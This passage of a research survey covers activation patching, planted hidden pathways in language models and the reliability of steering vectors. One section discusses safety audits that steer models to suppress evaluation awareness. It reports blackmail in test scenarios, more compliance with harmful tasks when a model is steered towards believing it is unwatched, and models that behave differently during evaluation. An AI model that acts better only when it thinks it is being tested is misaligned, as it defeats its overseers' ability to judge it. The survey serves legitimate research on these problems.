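Liu and Chen set the threshold b above the highest value of u·x on any prompt in the experiment. The unit is therefore always zero without an intervention, and the model's answers don't change. They planted 24 units at a time, half along directions in which natural activations vary a lot and half along directions in which they hardly vary. The units affected the output in one of four ways:

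- through new units that are otherwise silent;
- through one existing neuron;
- through 64 existing neurons;
- through 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unusual.

The interventions included whole-state patches, differences of means at various strengths, and several versions of DAS. Liu and Chen ran each one with the planted pathways on and off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a success by the wrong mechanism.

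They then tested whether the distance between the patched activation and natural ones could identify these cases. One measure was the distance to the nearest natural activation. The other used local principal component analysis (PCA) to measure the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations. Among successful interventions on the pronoun task, both measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Neither measure's AUROC exceeded 0.62 on either task.

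A score below 0.5 means that successes by the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is often enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one. Distance was more informative when they included failed interventions, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.84 for identifying interventions in which the planted pathway supplied most of the decision. But it doesn't help with successful interventions, which are the ones researchers draw conclusions from.

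In a small artificial network, distance thresholds that caught 90% of pernicious cases also flagged between 93% and nearly 100% of harmless changes in the null space, depending on the distance measure.

The interpretability library *reward-lens* (2026) labels patches using a similar distance, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the covariance of natural activations. It flags an activation whose distance is above 2, and labels the divergence pernicious if the patch also has at least 10% of the original effect. In Liu and Chen's tests, Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.82 among successful interventions. The threshold is also questionable because the distance grows with the number of dimensions. With 100 independent Gaussian dimensions, a typical natural activation is about 10 from the mean, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything unless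 the library rescales the distance. Adding the effect-size criterion doesn't solve the problem, since a genuine mechanism can also have a large effect.

### Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges

Liu and Chen's alternative is to test whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers. Their measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), works as follows:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group them by answer. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
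2. Carry out the intervention, and record the answer and the logit difference in its favour.
3. Repeat the intervention, but move any later neuron that is outside its range for that answer back to the nearest limit. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected values from earlier ones.
4. Divide the loss in the logit difference by the median logit difference on natural prompts, counting any gain as zero.

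Suppose an intervention makes the model favour "she" by 4 logits, and clamping reduces this to 1. If the median on natural prompts is 3, HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. A change in the null space has an HPC of zero because it doesn't affect later neurons.

The table gives each method's AUROC for detecting interventions that succeed through the wrong mechanism. Each AUROC range covers all four models and both tasks. "Visible" pathways push individual neurons outside their natural ranges, while "in-range" pathways keep each neuron within its natural range and change only the combination of values.

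| Method | Visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' output test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Distance measured in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

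Grant and colleagues' test isolates the part of a patched activation that differs from nearby natural ones, adds it to other natural activations, and checks whether the output changes. Measuring distance in later layers works better than most checks at the patched site, but clamping works best on visible pathways because it tests whether the unusual activity affects the decision.

These scores are high partly because clamping a new unit that is always zero on natural prompts switches it off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen define a success by the wrong mechanism. They therefore treat the visible pathways as a basic check of the method. The scores are also averages over separate experimental configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions from all configurations, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on visible pathways in GPT-2's pronoun task.

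In-range pathways are the harder test. Clamping is unreliable on them because no individual neuron is outside its range, which leaves little to clamp. In GPT-2, it scored 0.94 on "is" and "are" but 0.54 on pronouns, and in the three larger models it scored between 0.39 and 0.70.

To detect unusual combinations, Liu and Chen first projected each later layer's activation onto a surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer. This raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" and "are" task. But the score on pronouns was still only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, so a low HPC doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

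### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

The planted pathways show what each test can detect, but not how often hidden pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied clamping to the four models without planted units, adding the name task in all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted the successful interventions with an HPC above 1, where clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference.

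In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful whole-state patches, difference-of-means interventions and DAS patches met this criterion. In Qwen, none did in the main comparison. But Qwen had only 1,053 successes on the pronoun task, because interventions at the subject rarely changed its answer.

They also tried a restricted version of DAS that excludes the direction found by ordinary DAS and the directions in which activations vary most. If the excluded directions contained the whole signal, any success would have to come from elsewhere. In Pythia-6.9B, with one main component excluded, the restricted version still succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, depending on the task, but none of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This is probably because the remaining directions still contained some of the genuine signal.

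In Qwen, by contrast, 49 of 154 restricted DAS successes (32%) on "is" and "are" had an HPC above 1 when one component was excluded, as did 47 of 155 (30%) when four were excluded. On pronouns, the shares were 14% and 12%. All these cases came from patching the final token at layer 20. They involved neurons that are active on ordinary prompts but that the patch pushed outside their usual range.

These are unconfirmed candidates for hidden pathways. Later layers may respond to clamping in a way that exaggerates the loss, much like the self-repair that follows an ablation. Even so, the result is a good reason to run further tests before treating successful restricted DAS as evidence of a natural mechanism.

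The near-absence of such cases elsewhere is only weakly reassuring. When Liu and Chen applied the same criterion to planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94% of the successes that used visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. Unmodified models could therefore contain many in-range pathways that the criterion would miss.

The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final token, and in the two largest models it clamps them only in every second layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that many effects of learned directions depend on changes in attention. Clamping would detect such an effect only if the effect also pushed some of these neurons outside their ranges.

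### Training interventions to stay near natural states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by changing how DAS is trained. They used the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which Grant had introduced in *Model Alignment Search* (2025). For each patch, they collect natural activations that have the feature values the patched activation should have, and average them to get a target h_CL. The extra loss is

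L_CL = ½‖h′ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h′, h_CL)

where h′ is the patched activation. They multiply this by a chosen weight and add it to the usual DAS loss.

In the Llama-based model, small weights reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering DAS accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of the CL loss alone reduced the distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Directions trained this way also transferred better to classes not used in training. Across 30 training runs, distance explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on new classes, but accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in distance.

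The CL loss reduces all divergence, whether or not it is harmful. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the removal of hidden pathways. It also requires natural examples with the right combination of feature values, and the original Llama dataset had so few that they had to generate more. An average of natural activations also may not be natural. In their toy network, for example, the average of the two class A states doesn't lead to the answer A.

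Other methods correct the activation during the intervention. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on a billion natural activations. They add noise to a steered activation and let the diffusion model remove it, which moves the activation back towards natural ones while keeping much of the intended change. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes another approach, which steers along a curved path through natural states. But Liu and Chen's distance results show that an activation that looks natural at the site of the intervention can still work through a hidden pathway.

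Liu and Chen instead trained DAS with a penalty on the distance between later MLP activations and those on natural prompts with the intended answer. They tested it only in GPT-2, where DAS without the penalty relied heavily on the planted pathways. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, at least 98.5% of successes came mostly from these pathways without the penalty, compared with less than 5% with it. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS with the penalty had usually found the model's own mechanism.

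The penalty didn't fix restricted DAS. On the same task, it lowered the success rate from 66% to 17% for pathways through one existing neuron, but only from 52.5% to 41% for new silent units and from 34.5% to 30% for pathways through 64 neurons. Between 92 and 100% of the remaining successes still came mostly from the planted pathways. When the genuine signal isn't available, the penalty can make false successes rarer, but the remaining successes still can't be trusted. The experiment also provides little evidence about in-range pathways, because unrestricted DAS hadn't used them in these runs even without the penalty.

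## Steering a model and measuring the effect across inputs

An intervention can act through a model's normal computation and still fail on many inputs. This matters most for steering, because people usually want to use a steering vector on text they haven't tested. Studies often report one average effect per behaviour, and that average can be positive even when the vector has the opposite of the intended effect on a large share of the inputs.

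### The procedure

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models with a difference of means on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the sets concern a model's opinions, personality or attitude to human control. Each question has two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour that the set tests for. In one question, the model has to say whether it would make the statement "I can maximize my goals better by being secretive and working unobserved". Answering "Yes" counts as believing that humans aren't watching it.

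For each behaviour, the procedure was as follows:

1. Use 40% of the questions to compute the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for testing.
2. Append the positive answer to each question in the first group and save the activation at the answer token. Do the same with the negative answer. The two versions form a contrast pair.
3. Subtract the average negative activation from the average positive one to get the steering vector v.
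4. Compare the layers on the second group and keep the one where steering works best.
5. On each test question, add λv at the last token for several strengths λ, and record the logit difference m between the positive and the negative answer.

The best layer was nearly the same for most behaviours, so Tan and colleagues used one layer per model for every behaviour, layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-chat. They steered at strengths of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. At strength 1, the vector moves an activation by the average distance between the two classes.

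When the model generates free text, the experimenter must also choose whether to steer at the prompt's tokens, at each generated token, or both. Steering at the prompt's tokens affects the answer only through attention, while steering at every generated token acts again at each step. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, argues that a comparison of steering results must specify the layers, the token positions and the exact edit, because the same direction can be used in several interventions.

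### Steerability as a slope

Tan and colleagues define steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits the logit difference as a function of strength. Because their strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares slope is

s = Σ λᵢ mᵢ / Σ λᵢ²

where mᵢ is the logit difference at strength λᵢ. A slope of 1.5 means that each additional unit of strength raises the logit difference by about 1.5. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because the vector moves it away from the intended behaviour.

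The slope describes a change in preference, which may be too small to change the answer. If the logit difference is −4 without steering and the slope is 1.5, steering at strength 1.5 raises the difference only to −1.75, and the model still gives the negative answer. The slope can also miss an effect that isn't linear. If steering in either direction lowers the logit difference by the same amount, the slope is zero however large the effect is.

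Averaging over inputs hides more. Suppose six inputs have a slope of 1.5 and four have a slope of −0.5. The mean is

(6 × 1.5 − 4 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.7

which is also the mean for ten inputs that all have a slope of 0.7. In the first case the vector moves 40% of inputs the wrong way, and in the second it moves none. A steering result should therefore include the distribution of slopes, or at least the share that are negative.

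If a steering vector has no consistent effect, small random shifts will move about half the inputs in each direction. A share of negative slopes near 50% can therefore mean that the vector does almost nothing, so we also need to know how large those slopes are.

### Variation across inputs and answer formats

Tan and colleagues found large variation within every behaviour. For some of the easiest behaviours to steer, such as accepting a change to a neutral goal, most slopes lay around a single positive value. For behaviours that were harder to steer, the slopes more often formed two separate clusters, one of which was sometimes negative. For several behaviours, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable.

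Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. A new search on the worst cases picked the same layer for almost all of them, so the choice of layer was not the cause. Tan and colleagues suggest that the examples may be poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or that the behaviour may be several different ones.

Part of the variation comes from the answer format. The researchers randomized whether the positive answer was labelled A or B and, where it applied, whether it was "Yes" or "No", but steerability still depended on both. Many behaviours were easier to steer when the positive answer was "Yes", while the letter that made steering easier varied by behaviour.

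Such a bias could make half the inputs anti-steerable. Suppose the vector's effect on the intended behaviour adds 0.5 to the slope, and a tendency towards "Yes" adds 0.7 when "Yes" is the positive answer and subtracts 0.7 when "No" is. The slopes are then 1.2 and −0.2. The mean is still 0.5, but the vector steers the model the wrong way on every question where "No" is the positive answer.

Balancing the training data did not prevent this bias. Calibrating the model's answers would not remove it either, because calibration shifts the logit difference by the same amount at every strength and leaves the slope unchanged. Computing the mean slope separately for each label and answer word can reveal the bias. In Tan and colleagues' data, the label and answer word explained much of the variance for some behaviours but left most of it unexplained for others, so equal slopes across formats don't guarantee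 a reliable vector.

### Transfer to changed prompts

Tan and colleagues also tested whether a vector still works when the instructions change. They computed each vector with an ordinary system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and concise assistant, then applied it to questions that began with an instruction for or against the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." In other tests, they computed the vector under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user's message discouraged the behaviour, or the reverse. They gave all the vectors for a behaviour the same length to keep the comparison fair.

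The behaviours that were easiest to steer with the original prompts were mostly also the easiest with changed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. But steerability was lower on average with changed prompts, especially in Qwen. Rank correlation compares only the order of the behaviours, so it would still be 1 if every slope halved.

Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and how well the vectors transferred was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The relationship is weak but inconvenient, because people mostly want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

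The ranking of behaviours was also similar in the two models, with a correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

### Seven ways to write the examples

If the dataset matters so much, a better prompt format might produce a better vector. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on 36 of these behaviours in the same Llama model. They varied three elements of the examples used to compute the vector:

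- an answer already appended to the question;
- an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour;
- five worked examples that show or avoid it.

Using one, two or all three of these gives seven prompt types. Braun and colleagues computed a vector for each type from 250 examples and tested every vector on the same 500 plain questions. They counted an input as anti-steerable if steering at strength 1 lowered its logit difference, a slightly different criterion from a negative slope.

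Every prompt type had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the prompt type, 29 to 43% of inputs moved the wrong way. That share varied much more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. For the six behaviours that were hardest to steer, some prompt types had a negative average effect. Rewriting the examples therefore seems unlikely to fix a behaviour that steers badly.

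Vectors from different prompt types differed a lot, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Small sample size can't explain this, because vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 examples of the same type had cosines above 0.99. Braun and colleagues point out that an activation at the answer token reflects preparation for the next token, while an activation just before it reflects the choice of answer. These quite different vectors had similar effects, which is a practical example of non-uniqueness.

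Both studies rely on multiple-choice questions and on Llama-2-7b-chat, an old model. Tan and colleagues also tested Qwen and ran a few checks on other models. The exact shares may not carry over to newer models or free text, but the studies are strong evidence that one can infer little about individual inputs from a positive mean effect. Braun and colleagues also looked for geometric signs of a good vector in the training activations, and found in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors for easily steered behaviours stabilise with fewer examples.

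### Controls for the direction

A large enough change in any direction will alter a model's output, so the simplest control is to steer with random vectors of the same length. One random vector isn't enough, because their effects vary. If the real vector were no different from 19 random ones, it would still have the largest effect 1 time in 20.

Random directions are a weak control, though. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so adding it hardly moves the activation along that feature. A vector computed from real text is more likely to point in a direction along which activations vary and to which later layers respond.

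*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a control closer to the real procedure, the difference of means between two randomly assigned groups of training examples. This vector gets shorter with more examples because the two means move closer together, so it needs rescaling to the length of the real steering vector. A vector from contrast pairs about something unrelated is a still stricter control, because it comes from a real difference in meaning.

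Adding the reversed vector, −v, should have the opposite effect. As with patching, an intervention that only damages the model can bring a negative logit difference closer to zero and look like successful steering. If −v also raises the logit difference, damage is the more likely explanation.

Reversing a steering vector can also show whether a side effect depends on the vector's direction. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes raised Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Reversing the vectors eliminated some of these gains or turned them into losses, so those gains probably came from the particular concepts being steered and not from small disturbances in general.

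### Side effects and free text

A multiple-choice test records the model's preference at a single token, so it can't show whether the model would repeat itself or ignore the question in a longer answer. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which multiple-choice scores generally agreed with free-text results, but they also list their reliance on multiple choice as a limitation. Free text is therefore worth testing directly, along with abilities that the steering isn't meant to affect, such as mathematics, following instructions and refusing harmful requests.

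*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering free text, uses a language model to rate each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it expresses the intended concept (C), whether it is relevant to the instruction (I), and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero. A response that expresses the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

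The ratings are only moderately reliable. Yang and colleagues report that in *AxBench*'s own check, five people each rated 30 responses. The language model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the human ratings, and the correlation among the humans was 0.57. Averages over hundreds of concepts can still be informative, but small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

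### Is steering better than a prompt?

Before using a steering vector for control, researchers should check whether asking the model for the same behavior works as well. Fine-tuning on the same examples is another useful baseline. These comparisons show whether steering has any practical advantage, but not whether the vector represents the concept.

*AxBench*, subtitled "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", made these comparisons standard. Its prompting baseline is strong. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that its own version of that baseline scored 1.079 out of 2 overall on Gemma-2-9B, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

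*Steering LLMs?* disputes this conclusion, arguing that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. But the researchers chose the best of 20 steering strengths for each feature, whereas a prompt has no strength to adjust. Researchers should choose the strength using data separate from the test data, as they should when choosing a probe's layer. Otherwise, steering gets an unfair advantage.

Yang and colleagues made the most extensive recent comparison, testing 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of 500 concepts, they generated 72 pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. They measured expression of the concept and eleven possible side effects, including changes in knowledge, mathematics, social bias and susceptibility to jailbreaks.

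The table shows part of their results for the 2B model on 50 concepts. The first three columns of numbers give changes on the 0–2 scales with English prompts. The last column gives the average share of the improvement in the overall score that remained with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
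| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights. A-PSR steers at every layer and learns how strongly to steer each token. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction by gradient descent, and FLAS uses a separate network to produce the intervention from a description of the concept. Yang and colleagues left ten of the 23 methods out of their own table because they improved the overall score by less than 0.1. The ten include linear probes, principal components and both SAE methods.

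A-PSR expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt did, but it also had greater side effects. In the main test on all 500 concepts, it raised the concept score by 1.20 in the 2B model and 1.30 in the 9B model, while the eleven side-effect measures worsened by an average of 11% and 12% of their ranges, respectively. Every steering method that had a stronger effect than the prompt also had greater side effects.

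This conclusion hardly depends on how much weight each side effect gets. For each model, in more than 99.8% of a million random weightings, no method beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. When the weightings concentrated on a few side effects, the figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore reasonably prefer a steering method.

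Changing the language affected the quality of the text more than the concept. For the difference of means, the gain in concept stayed at 0.31, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Measuring only the intended behaviour would have made the transfer look almost perfect. FLAS was an exception, as its gain in concept fell from 1.06 to 0.47.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to steering in the smaller model, because Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, while Tan and colleagues found that layer 14 of the same model worked best for many of their behaviours. But it may also favour steering, because most steering methods used the best of 14 strengths, chosen on the evaluation data, while the prompt had only one setting.

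The concepts also favour prompting, because most are things a model can easily include when asked. The result is therefore weaker evidence about behaviours that a model resists or conceals. *RealControlBench* (2026) extends the comparison with prompting to agents' decisions about using tools and their awareness of safety risks.

### Steering in safety audits

Prompting is less useful when an auditor wants to change something the model may not reveal. A model that recognizes a safety test might behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) that the model shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and doesn't always put it into words. Auditors can try to suppress this awareness by steering and then check whether the model behaves worse.

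Anthropic has done this in several audits. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used both SAE features and vectors from contrast pairs. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) again lists evaluation awareness among the subjects Anthropic investigated, and it prompted a replication by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI used GLM-5, an open-weight model, and a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail.

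The team published its results in a LessWrong forum post. Smith summarizes the post in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, but the summary is AI-generated, so its details are less certain than those of the studies above. The main vector came from the difference between texts about an evaluation and texts about real deployment. The team added it at all layers at once, as Anthropic had done, and used tests of mathematics and tool use to check that the model still functioned.

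The team also used control vectors from unrelated contrast pairs. One, derived from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf", changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the evaluation vector did. The model typically resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did and often stated that it was in an evaluation.

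Suppose steering against evaluation awareness raises the rate of blackmail from 10% to 40%, while unrelated vectors give rates between 5% and 45%. The increase shows that the model can resort to blackmail when its activations are altered in some ways, but not that awareness of the test had been holding it back. To show that, researchers would need to compare the evaluation vector with many unrelated vectors of the same length and find that it has a clearly larger effect. The AISI team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour during tests, but considers the evidence incomplete.

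A model with known behaviour allows a more direct test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model act during an evaluation as it would in deployment. This is good evidence that the method can work, although awareness trained into a model may be easier to suppress than awareness that arose by itself.

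*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering Qwen3 towards unawareness of being tested doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks, but that the effect differed between models.

Even when steering has a clear effect, it can be hard to tell which side of a contrast caused it. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) used 270 contrast pairs that differed in whether an automated grader or a human would assess the work. In scenarios involving murder and corporate espionage, steering towards the automated grader made the model's behaviour worse, and steering towards the human made it better. In the blackmail scenario, the only effect was a slight improvement when steering towards the automated grader. Steering towards one kind of grader with this vector also steers away from the other, so it's unclear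 from these tests alone which change matters. In a follow-up to the post, steering towards the human grader with a separate vector also reduced misbehaviour.

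## Predicting whether a direction will steer

A steering vector can work well for one behaviour and hardly at all for another. Testing this directly requires steering at many layers and strengths and scoring all the outputs, so researchers have looked for ways to predict failure from the activations they use to compute the vector. Simple measures of these activations predict fairly well which behaviours respond to steering on multiple-choice questions, but they are much less informative about individual inputs.

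### Directional agreement and d′

Suppose a researcher has n pairs of examples and subtracts the negative activation from the positive one in each pair. This gives the differences Δ₁ to Δₙ, and their average is the steering vector v. Directional agreement is the mean cosine between the differences and v:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(Δᵢ, v)

It is 1 if all the differences point the same way. The cosine ignores length, so differences of unequal length don't lower the agreement.

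The discriminability index, d′, depends only on where the activations lie along v. It is the distance between the two class averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two classes along v, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances of those positions. Making v longer or shorter doesn't change d′.

The table shows three made-up datasets, each with two coordinates and three pairs. The average difference is (3, 0) in all three, so they give the same steering vector.

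| Dataset | Negative activations | Positive activations | Agreement | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) | (2, 1), (3, 0), (4, −1) | 0.97 | 3 |
| B | (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) | (2, 4), (3, 0), (4, −4) | 0.73 | 3 |
| C | (−3, 0), (0, 0), (3, 0) | (0, 1), (3, 0), (6, −1) | 0.97 | 1 |

In dataset A, the differences are (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1), and their cosines with v are 0.95, 1 and 0.95. Along v, the class averages are 0 and 3 and both variances are 1, so d′ is 3. In dataset B, the differences vary more perpendicular to v, which lowers the agreement but doesn't affect d′. In dataset C, the examples vary more along v, which lowers d′. The two members of each pair move together, so this variation cancels in the differences and the agreement stays the same.

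The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) counts the variance in every coordinate, so it can be very low even when d′ is high.

Small samples inflate both measures, because they are computed on the same examples as v. If n differences have equal length and point in unrelated directions, their agreement is still about 1/√n, which is 0.45 for five pairs and 0.06 for 250. If two classes have the same distribution, with equal variance in each of d dimensions, d′ is still about √(2d/n), where n is now the number of examples per class. With 4,096 dimensions and 300 examples per class, that is 5.2. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller, but it is safer to compute d′ on examples not used to compute v.

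An SAE feature comes without pairs, so neither measure applies to it directly, and Khan and colleagues used the crowding of decoder directions instead.

### Which behaviours respond to steering

Braun and colleagues compared both measures with steering results on their 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, the differences mostly pointed along v, and the two classes formed tight, separate clusters along it. For the hardest, the differences were scattered, some almost perpendicular to v, and the classes overlapped. Higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with a larger average effect and a smaller share of anti-steerable inputs.

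*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. If so, the unreliability comes more from averaging differences that point in different directions than from averaging differences of unequal length. Consistent with this, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that scaling every difference to the same length before averaging hardly changed the direction of the steering vector.

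Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison to six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and to 38 datasets, of which 26 concern personality and opinions, five concern truth, and seven concern safety. They computed the vector and the measures on half of each dataset, then used the other half to measure steerability with Tan and colleagues' slope. They treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation.

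They also tested manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. Manifold capacity is high if the two classes remain separable after random projection into only a few dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences effectively fill. The ranges in the table cover the six models, and the last two columns pool the models after removing average differences between datasets or between layers.

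| Measure | Correlation with steerability | Rank correlation | Correlation, datasets controlled | Correlation, layers controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

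Bhattarai and Alhanai call SNR the best predictor. SNR has the highest ordinary correlation in five of the six models, but directional agreement has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. The differences are small enough that either measure works.

To explain the result, they used their simulation, where the true direction is known. Directional agreement and SNR correlated about equally well with recovery of that direction (rank correlations of 0.90 and 0.91). SNR correlated only weakly with the number of other active features (−0.33) and hardly at all with how much the features overlapped. They suggest that both measures predict steerability because both reflect how close the vector is to the feature's true direction. This is plausible, but the simulation has no output to steer, so it tests only the link between SNR and recovery.

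The evidence from real models is correlational, as Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge, and it comes entirely from multiple-choice questions. Observations from neighbouring layers of the same dataset are also far from independent, so the observations from the 38 datasets provide less evidence than the same number of independent observations would.

### The length of the vector

Part of the correlation may come from differences in vector length, because Bhattarai and Alhanai added λv without first scaling the vectors to the same length. A longer v raises SNR, which contains the squared length of v, and also raises the slope, because each unit of λ moves the activation further.

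Suppose two datasets each have a total variance of 8,000, and the model's output changes by 0.5 logits per unit of distance along either direction. If one vector has length 4 and the other length 8, their SNRs are 0.002 and 0.008 and their slopes are 2 and 4. SNR then predicts the slope perfectly, although neither direction is better than the other.

In Bhattarai and Alhanai's own results, length seems to matter but can't explain the whole result. On the personality datasets, the squared length alone had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability in the Qwen and Gemma models. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, its correlation was higher than that of SNR (0.67 against 0.58). But in the two Llama models its correlation was close to zero (−0.03 and 0.12), while that of SNR was 0.70 and 0.65.

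Directional agreement doesn't avoid the problem, although it ignores the length of each difference. The length of v is the average of ‖Δᵢ‖ cos(Δᵢ, v), so if all the differences have length L, then

‖v‖ = L × agreement

Differences that point in similar directions add up to a longer vector, which has a steeper slope. Yu and colleagues found that when the model more strongly preferred one member of a pair to the other, the differences were longer and more consistent, and the resulting vectors steered more strongly. Scaling the vectors to the same length removed much of this advantage.

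Braun and colleagues' finding about anti-steerable inputs is stronger evidence that agreement also reflects the quality of the direction. As long as the response is roughly linear, lengthening a vector enlarges its effect but doesn't change its sign, so the lower share of anti-steerable inputs is hard to attribute to length.

Researchers can remove the problem by scaling all vectors at a layer to the same length, or by dividing each slope by ‖v‖. Any remaining correlation must come from something other than the distance moved.

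### Choosing a layer

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used d′ to choose which layer to steer. They tested five behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards, in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. Trying 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 runs per behaviour, compared with five runs for the layer with the highest d′ alone and 15 for the three layers with the highest d′.

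They also tested free text, where the choice of token is less obvious. They computed vectors from the average over all response tokens, from the last prompt token, or from the last response token. The table shows what fraction of the best layer's improvement over no steering each shortcut achieved (median over models and behaviours).

| Setting | Layer with the highest d′ | Best of the top three |
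|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last response token | 33% | 90% |

Some large failures are not visible in the medians. For hallucination in Llama, with vectors from the last prompt token, steering at the layer with the highest d′ raised the score from 0.28 to only 0.44, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.97. The test sets had only 50 questions or 32 prompts. At an accuracy of 80% on 50 questions, the standard error is almost 6 percentage points, so small gaps between layers could be due to chance.

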